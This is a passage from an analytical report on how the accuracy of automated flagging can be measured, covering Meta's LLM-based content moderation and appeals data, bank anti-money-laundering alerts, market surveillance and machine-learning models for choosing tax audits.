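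Prevalence still does not measure recall, because it falls both when Meta catches more violations and when people commit fewer, and Meta does not know the total number of violations. It also counts views rather than posts, so a threat that only its target reads counts once, while a violent clip that goes viral counts millions of times.

Meta reports that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and it attributes the drop to LLMs. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Both explanations are plausible, but prevalence alone cannot confirm either.

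In March 2026 Meta announced that it had begun to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The apparent fall in nudity may therefore be partly due to a change in measurement. If the AI that labels the sample misses the same violations as the AI that removes posts, measured prevalence will be lower than actual prevalence.

### Language models take over from reviewers

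By 2026, LLMs had taken over half of Meta's content review from human reviewers. This was in addition to the removals that older software already made automatically. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would cut back on outside contractors, who had long done much of the manual work. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the change will save billions of dollars. Meta denies that money is the motive and says that LLMs do the work better.

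Its evidence is a set of internal tests in which LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Suppose that human reviewers correctly remove 900 posts and wrongly remove 100. If "mistakes" means wrong removals, LLMs would correctly remove 990 and wrongly remove 87. The share of removals that are wrong would fall from 10% to about 8%, or one in twelve.

These averages are much more modest than the results Meta chose to publicise in March. Meta reported that AI caught more than twice as many cases of adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. These early examples probably came from areas where the new models do unusually well.

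Employees are less satisfied. One insider in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* complained that the models still remove harmless posts, or hide them without telling the user, and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid rollout. According to heise online, critics inside the company also think Meta does not measure the models' performance adequately, which Meta disputes. By November the complaints were harsher. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports Guardian interviews in which employees said their teams were half to two-thirds of their former size. They thought the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and that users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected.

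A few unnamed employees cannot establish an error rate, and some of them have seen colleagues lose their jobs to the system they criticise. Meta's precision did not fall in the first half of 2026, which is evidence against a general collapse by then. But the employees are mostly worried about hard cases and smaller languages, which barely affect a worldwide average. In the statement Dupré quotes, Meta also did not specify which model, policies or languages its tests covered. The choice of model matters because Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

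### Why half of disputed removals can be wrong

Appeals Centre Europe, a body outside the company, reports much less favourable results. It settles disputes between users and platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Its staff look at the post and judge whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, staff disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where they could review the content. They overturned 52% of the removals they reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave a post online. They disagreed in 70% of the cases where users had reported a post as hate speech and the platform had kept it up.

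The 52% can be consistent with Meta's error rate of about 9%, because Meta samples from all its removals, whereas the Appeals Centre sees only those that users dispute. Suppose a platform makes 100,000 removals, of which 9,000 are wrong. If 1.1% of the wronged users and 0.1% of the other 91,000 go to the Appeals Centre, it receives 99 disputes from the first group and 91 from the second. A perfectly accurate reviewer would then overturn 99 of 190 removals, or 52%. Both figures can therefore be right if users with a good case are about eleven times as likely to pursue it as users without one.

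Meta's 9% could still be wrong. The same 52% could result from an error rate of 3% or 20%, depending on who chose to complain, so an overturn rate alone is weak evidence of the error rate among all removals. The Appeals Centre may also interpret a policy differently from Meta's labellers, and its decisions are not binding.

Facebook's complaint records show the same effect on a much larger scale. In the first half of 2025, the platform removed 23.8 million posts and other ordinary items in the EU, 81% of them automatically, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Users filed 2.25 million complaints about removals, and Facebook restored 786,034 items, equal to 35% of the complaints but 3.3% of the removals.

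Meta's sampling later in the year suggested that one removal in ten was wrong. At that rate, about 2.4 million of these removals would have been mistakes, and users got roughly a third of them reversed. This suggests that most people who wrongly lose a post never get it back, but the estimate is rough because the sampling was worldwide, some complaints concerned earlier removals, and not every restored post had been removed by mistake.

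The rates also vary widely between policies:

| Policy | Items removed | Removed automatically | Complaints | Complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 389,031 | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 91% | 41,393 | 94% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
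| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |

Complaints succeed more often under the heavily automated nudity and cybersecurity policies than under the rules on bullying or incitement. This could be because software is less accurate than people or because users complain more selectively under those policies, and the table can't show which. Users complained about 23% of the removals for bullying but only 3% of those for cybersecurity. Perhaps people who lose a post over an insult usually feel wronged, whatever the rules say, while hardly anyone contests the removal of a link as malicious unless it was harmless.

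The selection is even stronger for posts that platforms leave online. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 such cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech or promote diversity in the media. These organisations look for violations and submit what they find, and the Appeals Centre agreed with them in 68% of cases. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, another group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of racist Instagram posts, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The Appeals Centre had reviewed 20 of them and found that all broke the rules. These cases are good evidence that serious violations stay up even after somebody reports them, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all hate speech the platforms miss.

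TikTok had the highest overturn rate for reported hate speech that stayed online, at 83% of 291 cases, compared with 74% on Instagram, 61% on Facebook and 58% on YouTube. For removals, its rate was 49%, between Instagram's 47% and Facebook's 55%. The platforms cannot be ranked by accuracy from these figures, because different people and organisations brought the cases. One case involved a TikTok video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about Russian missiles. The Appeals Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April 2026.

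Platforms also influence which cases anyone can review. The Appeals Centre decided another 7,378 disputes in the user's favour by default because the platform had not supplied the content. These default decisions are evidence of poor cooperation rather than wrong moderation decisions, and counting them as errors would raise the overturn rate to 88%. Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram. Across all platforms, the Appeals Centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions and overturned 35%.

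There is very little outside evidence on account bans, although they can do more harm than the removal of a single post. Meta closed 108.7 million Facebook accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 97% of them automatically. It closed nearly all of them under its account integrity rules, and many were presumably fake. After 3.8 million complaints, it restored 861,537 accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users who lose an account by mistake often have nowhere to turn except another AI system.

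The DSA also created a public database of moderation decisions. Platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each decision that restricts a user's content or account, including the grounds for it and whether they used automation. Researchers can use these statements to count decisions and see how much a platform relies on automation. But they can't calculate precision from the database, because platforms write each statement when they act, before anyone has checked whether the decision was right, and they can't calculate recall, because violations that platforms overlook generate no statement.

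### Languages other than English

The best public figures by language come from the same Facebook report, which gives an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatic removals that Meta later reversed. For ordinary content in English the rate was 10.7%. It was about twice as high in Spanish (20.6%), Italian (23.1%) and Maltese (24.7%), but lower in Polish (9.7%), Romanian (6.0%) and Slovenian (5.9%). The combined rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%, lower than in any single language, presumably because it also covers accounts and other items.

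So the rate does not simply rise as the number of speakers falls. Meta calls the rate a rough indicator because the company reverses some correct removals and leaves some wrong ones in place. Italians might complain more readily than Romanians, or reviewers might treat Italian complaints more generously.

A low overturn rate can be a sign of weak monitoring, because a monitor that rarely detects hate speech in a language will wrongly remove few posts in that language. The overturn rate for Slovak was 9.8%, slightly lower than for English. Yet when digiQ, a Slovak digital safety group, sent Appeals Centre Europe a large number of posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups, the Appeals Centre found violations in 84% of those it reviewed. Most were in Slovak and had either slipped past automated filters or never been assessed.

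Evidence from outside Europe is older and less complete. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), a post by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), cites leaked documents from several years ago, according to which Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This must mean that 77% of some set of deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%, since Meta can hardly have deleted 77% of all nonviolent posts in Arabic. The figure predates LLMs and cannot describe current systems. EFF also cites a 2025 study by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found errors and bias in the labelled examples for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hire few annotators who speak them. This problem may persist in newer models. Poor labels make a monitor less accurate, and its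 errors are also harder to detect if similar annotators label the test samples.

Meta's newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages, and the company says the newer systems also handle slang and regional code words better. But covering a language does not guarantee accurate judgments in it, and Meta does not break down its published averages of 13% and 10% by language.

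### After the cutback of 2025

Meta reduced its automated enforcement before it handed more review to LLMs. In January 2025 it announced that its systems would stop scanning for every kind of violation and focus on serious ones such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that scanning for every violation had "resulted in too many mistakes". Meta also dropped some restrictions on speech about immigration and gender.

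By the second quarter, Meta had cut its weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to the company's report for that quarter, which Nightingale quotes. But mistakes can fall without the monitor becoming more accurate, because a platform that removes half as many posts at the same precision also wrongly removes half as many. Social Media Today, a trade publication, made this objection at the time and pointed out that Meta was also finding less bullying before users reported it. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Facebook took action on only 3.4 million items for hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018.

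Did more harmful content reach users as a result? Meta's answer is that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, according to TechRound, a technology news site. Violent and graphic content increased much more over the following year:

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation of the change |
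|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | Partly, filters adjusted to make fewer wrong removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely, new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

The share roughly doubled in little more than a year, but Meta changed how it labels its samples during that time. As Social Media Today pointed out, this makes it hard to tell how much of the 2025 increase was real. Meta could settle this by relabelling some older samples under the new procedures and publishing both results.

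The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found in its own measurements that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse*, a machine-written summary in an OECD incident database, reports that abusive comments about US lawmakers tripled. The two figures may refer to different categories of comment. Both increases are far larger than any in Meta's figures for bullying.

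Part of the gap may arise because the two sides looked at different content. Suppose that comments about lawmakers make up one in 10,000 views on Facebook, and that the abusive share of them triples from 2% to 6%. The lawmakers would notice much more abuse, but prevalence across the whole platform would rise by only 0.0004 percentage points, which would disappear when Meta rounds to the nearest hundredth of a point.

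The two sides may also be counting different things. Prevalence measures violations of Meta's current rules, so it no longer includes a comment about immigrants that Meta used to ban and now permits. A campaign group may still call that comment hateful. Looser rules can lower measured prevalence even if people see the same comments.

The Center blames Meta's new policies for the rise. The timing fits, and less enforcement very likely had some effect. But political abuse also varies with the news, and 2026 was an election year in the United States. A comparison with similar comments on a platform that had not changed its rules would help separate the two causes.

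## Bank and market records: what surveillance alerts lead to

Meta can estimate its precision because a post usually contains the evidence of whether it broke a rule, but a payment usually doesn't show whether it involved a crime. A $9,000 deposit looks the same whether the customer sold a car or sold drugs. Bank records therefore mostly show what happened to each alert, and the share of alerts that pointed to a real crime remains largely unknown.

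### From alert to conviction

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) estimates what it costs banks to turn alerts into suspicious activity reports. The estimate leaves out the first three stages of the work, in which a bank runs its monitoring system, dismisses the alerts it considers false and builds cases from the rest. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, lacked detailed data on those stages.

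The best figures on alerts therefore come from the banks. Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by a lobby group for large US banks, covers 19 of them. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Thirteen banks estimated that they reported 42% of the cases they opened. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Together these figures give a rough picture of the process:

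| Stage | Number in 2017 | Per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 16 million | 1,000 |
| Cases opened (calculated from the 42%) | about 1.5 million | about 95 |
| Suspicious activity reports filed | 640,000 | 40 |
| Police inquiries (calculated from the 4%) | about 26,000 | about 2 |
| Convictions | unknown | unknown |

The calculated rows apply averages from some of the banks to all 19. The alerts concern only money laundering, while the reports also include fraud, so fewer than 40 in 1,000 alerts may lead to a report. But one report can cover several alerts, so the number could also be higher.

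Police inquiries to banks understate how much the police use the reports, because officers can search FinCEN's database directly. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), police and other authorized users ran 63.9 million searches that year. Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year. Much of the gap probably comes from follow-up reports on continuing activity, which public counts omit and which add about 20%, according to Thomson Reuters.

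About 20,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or 0.4%, named people under investigation in the FBI's five main programs for financial and organized crime, corruption and terrorism. In the same year, the FBI arrested 5,957 people whom it could link to a bank report, and courts convicted 2,795. That is about one conviction for every 1,700 suspicious activity reports, but this is not a success rate, because the FBI's count includes people linked only to routine reports of large cash transactions and leaves out other agencies. Many of the convictions must also concern reports from earlier years, and a single case can draw on many reports. In the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards, investigators reviewed 16,172 reports and obtained 96 convictions.

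A case linked to a bank report did not necessarily start with that report. IRS criminal investigators found a bank report on the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened in 2025, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with one. So the reports usually help investigators with suspects they already have.

Nobody can trace the reports further, because the police mostly do not record what became of them. In 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Justice to publish how often bank reports contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that none of the agencies the department asked had supplied these figures. The FBI's figures for 2025 are an improvement, but they show only that a report was linked to a conviction, not that it contributed to one. FinCEN surveyed about 1,400 users of its database, and 91% found the information valuable. However, the response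 rate was low, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that police officers will nearly always value more information.

### Where "90 to 95% false" comes from

Companies that sell monitoring software often say that 90 to 95% of bank alerts are false. Sayari's *Alert Adjudication AMLA Intelligence Brief* (2026), for example, describes a hypothetical bank with 10,000 alerts a day. In its calculation, each false alert takes half an hour, so the bank wastes up to 4,750 hours of work a day, or over €113 million a year.

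Researchers repeat similar figures, but the sources they cite assert them without data. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95 to 98% and cites *Anti Money Laundering in the EU*, a report from CEPS, a Brussels think tank. The report mentions the figure in brackets and names no source. Researchers also often cite *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (2018), published by Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence. It states that banks close over 95% of alerts at the first review and that about 98% never lead to a report, but it gives no data. Its author, Joshua Fruth, worked for a consultancy that advised banks on preventing money laundering.

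The figure is also quoted for a different stage of the process. According to AML Intelligence, a trade publication, Mijs of the European Banking Federation told a conference that 90% of suspicious activity *reports* were false positives. If that is right, the share of alerts that are false must be much higher, because banks dismiss most alerts before filing any reports.

Two industry surveys do contain original data, though neither has published its results bank by bank. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, about 96% of alerts did not lead to a report. The other, by the consultancy EY (2018), asked banks mainly in Europe what happened to their alerts and found large differences between types of business:

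| Outcome of alerts | Retail | Corporate | Wealth management | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed at the first review | 75.7% | 69.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| Caused by errors in the data | 1.1% | 15.0% | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| Investigated but not reported | 9.1% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 6.2% |
| Reported | 14.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The share of alerts that banks did not report ranged from 86% in retail banking to 99.8% in trading departments. A range of 90 to 95% fairly describes the middle, but the share is not fixed, and the data are old. The Bank Policy Institute's figures cover 2017, and EY ran its survey at the end of that year. Both surveys measure how many alerts banks did not report, which is not quite the same as how many were false.

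### Unreported and innocent

An analyst closes an alert after finding too little in the bank's data to justify suspicion. Skilled launderers arrange their payments to produce that result. When a bank does file a report, it is recording only a suspicion.

A bank's records can be identical whether 8% or 1% of its monitor's alerts identify criminals. Suppose the bank reports 40 of 1,000 alerts. If 30 of the reported customers are criminals, and so are 50 of the customers whose alerts the bank closed, the monitor's precision is 8%, twice the reporting rate, and the analysts have closed the alerts on most of the criminals. If ten of the reported customers are criminals and none of the others are, precision is 1%.

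Screening against sanctions lists has a much clearer ground truth, because the bank only needs to find out whether its customer is the person on the list. The Bank Policy Institute's members reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, when they screened payments and accounts. Some banks had found no true matches among their customers. With violations that rare, even an excellent monitor will produce mostly false flags.

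Missed laundering is even harder to count, but banks get some evidence from outside their own alerts. In 2025 US police forces sent banks the names of 6,883 suspects through FinCEN, and the banks found 64,259 matches in their records. A bank could roughly estimate its recall by checking how many of these customers it had already flagged. The estimate would be too high if police had found some of the suspects through earlier bank reports. Fruth writes that such requests often reveal accounts that a bank had failed to detect or investigate, but he does not say how many.

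Some failures do not appear in alert statistics. According to IBTimes UK's *The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Drive*, the Irish central bank fined the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase Europe €21.5 million in 2025 for failing to properly monitor transactions worth €176 billion. Its software could not read special characters in some wallet addresses, so many transactions bypassed the checks. Even perfect precision in the remaining alerts would not have revealed this.

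### Tests of machine learning

Most banks that try machine learning add it to their existing rules. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes one such bank, where payments pass through 70 to 100 rules. A trained model then scores some of the simpler alerts. In one version of the test, software closes the alerts with the lowest scores, and a separate team checks what it closed. In the other, the bank uses the scores only to decide which alerts investigators read first. The second version is safer, but it saves less work if the bank still has to read every alert.

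*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) tested a model of this kind on data from a real bank. It removed 80% of the false alerts and kept over 90% of the true ones. If a bank had 1,000 alerts and 40 were true, the model would leave about 192 false alerts and 36 true ones. Staff would have over three-quarters fewer alerts to review, but five out of six of those remaining would still be false. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarises a test at the Norwegian bank DNB that reduced manual reviews by 51% while detecting 80% of suspicious cases. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which cases were in the 20% it missed.

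A model that only sorts alerts cannot find a launderer whom the rules missed. It also does not learn to recognise laundering itself. Jensen and Iosifidis (2022), in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, define the target for such models as whether the bank should report a transaction, and in practice the examples come from past decisions by bank staff. If those staff regularly overlooked one kind of scheme, a model that copies them perfectly will overlook it too and still get a perfect score when tested against their decisions. Jensen and Iosifidis also found that researchers work on private data and often do not disclose which features their models use, so outsiders cannot repeat or compare the tests.

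Synthetic data avoids both problems, because the researchers know which of their invented customers are criminals and can share the data freely. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, took this approach in Project Aurora (2023). The project compared rules that each bank applies to its own customers with models that analyse payment networks across several banks. The cross-bank models found up to three times as many laundering schemes, with up to 80% fewer false positives. It is very plausible that a scheme spread over five banks is easier to detect with data from all five. But the designers of the data also decided how launderers behave, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real criminals, who would adapt. Jensen and Iosifidis make the same point about a smaller study that hid 25 simulated launderers among a Vietnamese bank's customers.

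Companies' own claims are harder to assess. When Google Cloud launched a monitoring product in 2023, it announced that HSBC had found two to four times as much suspicious activity with 60% fewer alerts. For a bank that started with 40 true alerts in 1,000, this would mean 80 to 160 in 400, raising precision from 4% to between 20 and 40%. But the figures come from the seller and its customer, who did not publish the data behind them. Sayari claims to reduce false positives from 90–95% to about 25%, but the 25% is a share of the original 10,000 alerts. Analysts would still receive 2,500 false alerts along with 500 to 1,000 real ones, so at least 70% of the alerts they read would be false.

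The newest proposals use LLMs to review alerts. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) give the model evidence on the customer, the payments and the relevant guidance. The model has to cite an item of evidence for each claim and list separately what supports suspicion, what contradicts it and what is missing. The system then changes a plausible detail and checks that the recommendation and the reasoning change accordingly. For example, if the model calls a payment suspicious because the recipient is a new shell company, the suspicion should weaken when the recipient is changed to a long-standing supplier. This test can expose reasoning that has nothing to do with the verdict, but it can't establish that the verdict is right, since a model may be consistently wrong.

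Banks that switch to new models face an awkward choice about what to compare them with. The Wolfsberg Group calls the old approach a "drag net" that led to low-quality reports, and warns that a better model may not detect everything that banks used to consider suspicious. It recommends removing defensive reports from the training data and sees little need to run the old and new systems side by side. This is reasonable, because a model that reproduces bad reports is no improvement, but it makes failure harder to recognise. If a new model drops half of the old reports, the bank can describe them all as noise, and without feedback from the police it has little evidence of whether they were. The Wolfsberg Group does suggest checking the quality of the reports that the new model would miss, which seems essential.

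### Crying wolf

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts offered an explanation for why banks file low-quality reports. In his model, a bank knows more than the government about how suspicious each payment is. It pays a fine if it fails to report a payment that turns out to be laundering, but it pays nothing for a needless report beyond the cost of writing it. Higher fines therefore lead it to report payments it finds less and less suspicious. The government has limited time to investigate and cannot tell which reports the bank took seriously.

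Raising the fine for failing to report illicit payments can reduce the number that police find. In a hypothetical example, a bank has 1,000 payments that each have a 20% chance of being illicit and 100,000 that each have a 0.5% chance. Each report costs the bank $20. If the fine is $1,000 per unreported illicit payment, reporting pays only when the chance exceeds 2%, so the bank reports only the first group. The police investigate all 1,000 reports and find 200 illicit payments. If the fine rises to $10,000, reporting pays above 0.2%, so the bank reports everything. The police now have 101,000 reports, of which 700 concern illicit payments. If they can still investigate only 1,000 and pick them at random, they will find about seven.

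Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would consider more carefully whether to file. The fines cannot fall to zero, because a bank that faces no fine has no reason to pay for monitoring.

The incentives in the model are realistic. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the Senate on behalf of the large banks, complains that examiners grade banks on measures such as the number of alerts and reports, rather than on whether these help to catch criminals. Banks have an interest in this argument, since it implies smaller fines and less work. But the number of reports has grown by about three-quarters from 2.75 million in 2019. The model predicts such growth if pressure on banks rises, though more fraud would also produce it.

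The weakest assumption is that the police cannot sort the reports, because a detective who already has a suspect can search the database for the one relevant report among millions. The IRS figures suggest that reports are used more often to support an existing investigation than to start one. Excessive reporting is therefore a serious problem for the reports meant to start investigations and a smaller one for the rest. Customers are affected either way, because every additional report puts somebody's finances into a police database, even if nobody reads it.

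US policy has begun to move in Takáts's direction. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance that a bank need not file a report merely because a customer's cash transactions come close to the $10,000 limit. Banks also have more freedom in handling activity that continues after a first report, and they need not document every decision not to file. Less documentation saves work but will leave less evidence about the alerts that banks close. In the EU, a new Anti-Money Laundering Authority is due to become fully operational in 2028, along with a common set of rules, according to IBTimes UK.

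### Customers who lose their accounts

For an innocent customer, the most serious consequence of a flag is often the loss of the account. A bank has good reasons to close the account even if it doubts the customer did anything wrong. FinCEN expects a further report every 90 days while suspicious activity continues, and the banks and other businesses it covers filed 416,135 of these follow-up reports in 2019. Closing the account ends both that work and the risk of a fine. The bank loses only the profit on one customer, which may be very little for an ordinary current account.

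Public data on how often this happens are poor. One exception is the data on US cannabis businesses, which banks must report however they behave because they are legal in many states but not under federal law. According to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), about 80% of these reports note only that the customer is in the cannabis trade, and about 13% record that the bank has ended the relationship. The trade is too unusual to generalize the 13% to other customers, but the figures show that a suspicious activity report need not involve any suspicion beyond the customer's line of business.

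If police follow up only about 4% of reports, a bank that closed the account after every report would mostly close accounts that the police never asked about. Some of these customers would be criminals whom the police had no time to investigate. Nobody has published a sample of closed accounts with an independent judgment on each, as Meta has done for removed posts, so the share of wrongful closures is unknown.

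Governments have responded to complaints about closures without measuring the errors. In August 2025 President Trump ordered US regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason to drop lawful customers. UK rules require banks to give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation when they end a contract made from April 28, 2026, with exceptions for suspected crime. The exceptions are understandable because the reports are secret, but they are likely to exclude many people whom a monitor has wrongly flagged from these protections.

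### Market surveillance

Trading departments had the worst results in EY's survey, and a whole year of their alerts commonly produced no report. The monitors behind those alerts look for money laundering. Exchanges, brokers and supervisors run separate monitors for insider dealing and market manipulation, which look for patterns such as a purchase of shares just before a takeover bid, or large orders that a trader cancels as soon as others react. EU and UK law requires trading venues and brokers to report suspicious orders and trades to the supervisor. In the United States, the industry's own regulator, FINRA, searches for manipulation across many exchanges at once, which matters because a trader can place misleading orders on one exchange and profit on another.

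A supervisor has better data than a bank because it can see every order and knows when a company announced its news, but intent is still hard to determine. A trader may cancel an order because the market moved, and someone who buys before a takeover bid may have guessed well. Supervisors publish counts of reports, investigations and fines, but these counts don't show the alerts' precision, let alone their recall.

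The UK's Financial Conduct Authority publishes the share of takeover announcements that follow an unusual movement in the company's share price, one measure that does not depend on flags. It plays a similar role to Meta's prevalence figure. A fall in this measure could mean that fewer people are trading on inside information, but press leaks and informed guesses also move prices, and insiders who trade in small amounts may not move them at all.

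## Tax records: what past audits reveal about selection models

Unlike banks and market supervisors, which seldom learn whether a flag was right, tax authorities usually find out, because an auditor checks the taxpayer's records and either changes the tax due or accepts the return. Tax authorities also keep the results for years, so researchers can work out which old returns a model would have picked instead.

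### Learning from audited returns

An audit selection model, such as the IRS's DIF formula, learns from a tax agency's past audits which entries on a return tend to go with unpaid tax. The agency checks the model's predictions on audited returns left out of training, then scores new returns and assigns auditors to those with the highest scores.

But a tax agency has results only for the returns it chose to audit, and those are rarely typical. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 builders and 1,000 restaurants, the agency audits 100 restaurants roughly at random and finds evasion in 30. It audits only 20 builders, each after a tip from a former employee, and finds evasion in 15. The tips do not appear on the tax returns, so a model trained on these audits will estimate a 75% risk of evasion for builders and 30% for restaurants. If only 10% of the other builders evade tax, auditors who follow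 the model will catch a third as many evaders as they would have caught by auditing the same number of restaurants.

Audits of builders would reveal that mistake when they found nothing, but the opposite mistake can last indefinitely. If a model wrongly gives hairdressers a low score, nobody audits them, so no audit result contradicts the score.

Selective labels also make models hard to test. When a model selects a return that nobody audited, there is no audit result to compare with the prediction.

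### What random audits cost

Random audits solve both problems, because the returns are typical and no official's hunch influenced the choice. The IRS runs them through its National Research Program. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports between 13,500 and 15,500 a year from 2010 to 2014. They made up only about 2% of all audits of 2014 returns. Examiners check nearly every line. The program oversamples some groups of taxpayers, but researchers can correct for this by weighting the returns.

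This thoroughness is expensive. *Refining public policies with machine learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues) cites an estimate of about $6,000 for the average audit of an individual, with all costs counted. At that price, 14,000 random audits a year would cost about $84 million, and random audits take longer than most. The audits recover some of this money as extra tax, but many of the people chosen have done nothing wrong and still have to produce their records.

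Even these audits miss some evasion, especially among people with the highest incomes. They could also become less useful if the IRS lets a model influence which returns are sampled. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* describes a pilot that uses AI to select cases for the program and reports that the IRS had not finished documenting the models. A sample chosen this way can still serve as ground truth, but only if every return has some chance of selection and the IRS records that chance.

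### Replaying Italian audits

Battaglini and colleagues looked for a way to do without random audits. The Italian tax agency gave them about 19 million returns from sole proprietors, covering income from 2007 to 2012, and the results of 257,701 audits. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees (here 1,000), on about 250 variables such as turnover, costs, sector and location. The model explains only 13% of the variation in detected evasion, so it predicts poorly for any single taxpayer. But it ranks groups well, in that returns with higher predictions contained more unpaid tax on average.

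The model is good at identifying wasted audits. If the agency had skipped the 10% of audits with the lowest predictions, it would have lost only about 3% of the evasion it detected. The 9% of audits with the lowest expected tax recovery brought in less, on average, than the roughly €1,700 each one cost. Selective labels do not affect these results, because officials had audited every return involved.

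Finding better audits to replace them is harder, because about 98% of returns had no audit. Battaglini and colleagues took advantage of the agency's five-year deadline. They treated audits in the first three years as the ones an office could have swapped. As replacements, they used returns of the same age from the same office that officials audited only in the fourth or fifth year. Those returns had been available all along, and their results are known. The researchers compared three ways of replacing the weakest 10% of audits:

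| Replacement | Change in detected evasion | Change in recovered tax |
|---|---|---|
| Later audits with the highest predictions | +39% | +29% |
| Average later audits | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| Returns with the highest predictions, audited or not | +83% | +65% |

The estimate in the last row is calculated by treating the model's predictions for unaudited returns as audit results, which ignores the problem of selective labels. This more than doubles the estimated gain, and Battaglini and colleagues call it speculative. A vendor that tested its product this way could advertise an 83% gain without falsifying any data.

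The 39% figure depends on the later audits being a fair substitute. The researchers argue that officials would not deliberately delay a promising case, since the business might go bankrupt first. Among returns with the same predicted evasion, early and late audits also found similar amounts.

The 39% figure comes from a simulation, and no auditor followed the model's advice. The offices eventually did the late audits anyway, so doing them sooner would have added little tax over the full five years. For a lasting gain, the offices would have to find more returns of the same quality among those nobody audited. The model also chose only from returns that officials eventually thought worth auditing, so their judgment may account for part of the 39%.

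Taxpayers might react to a selection model too. Battaglini and colleagues expect this to take a long time because the selection rules are secret, and they think evaders who did notice would report more income. Evaders could also learn which entries raise their score and change only those. Measuring the real gain requires a trial in which auditors visit the taxpayers a model selects, as in the trials in Senegal and India.

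About half of the gain comes from moving audits between different kinds of taxpayers. When the researchers allowed replacements only within the same income group, detected evasion rose by 18% instead of 39%. Restricting replacements to the same business sector gave the same result. An agency that wants to keep every sector under some threat of audit would have to accept the smaller gain.

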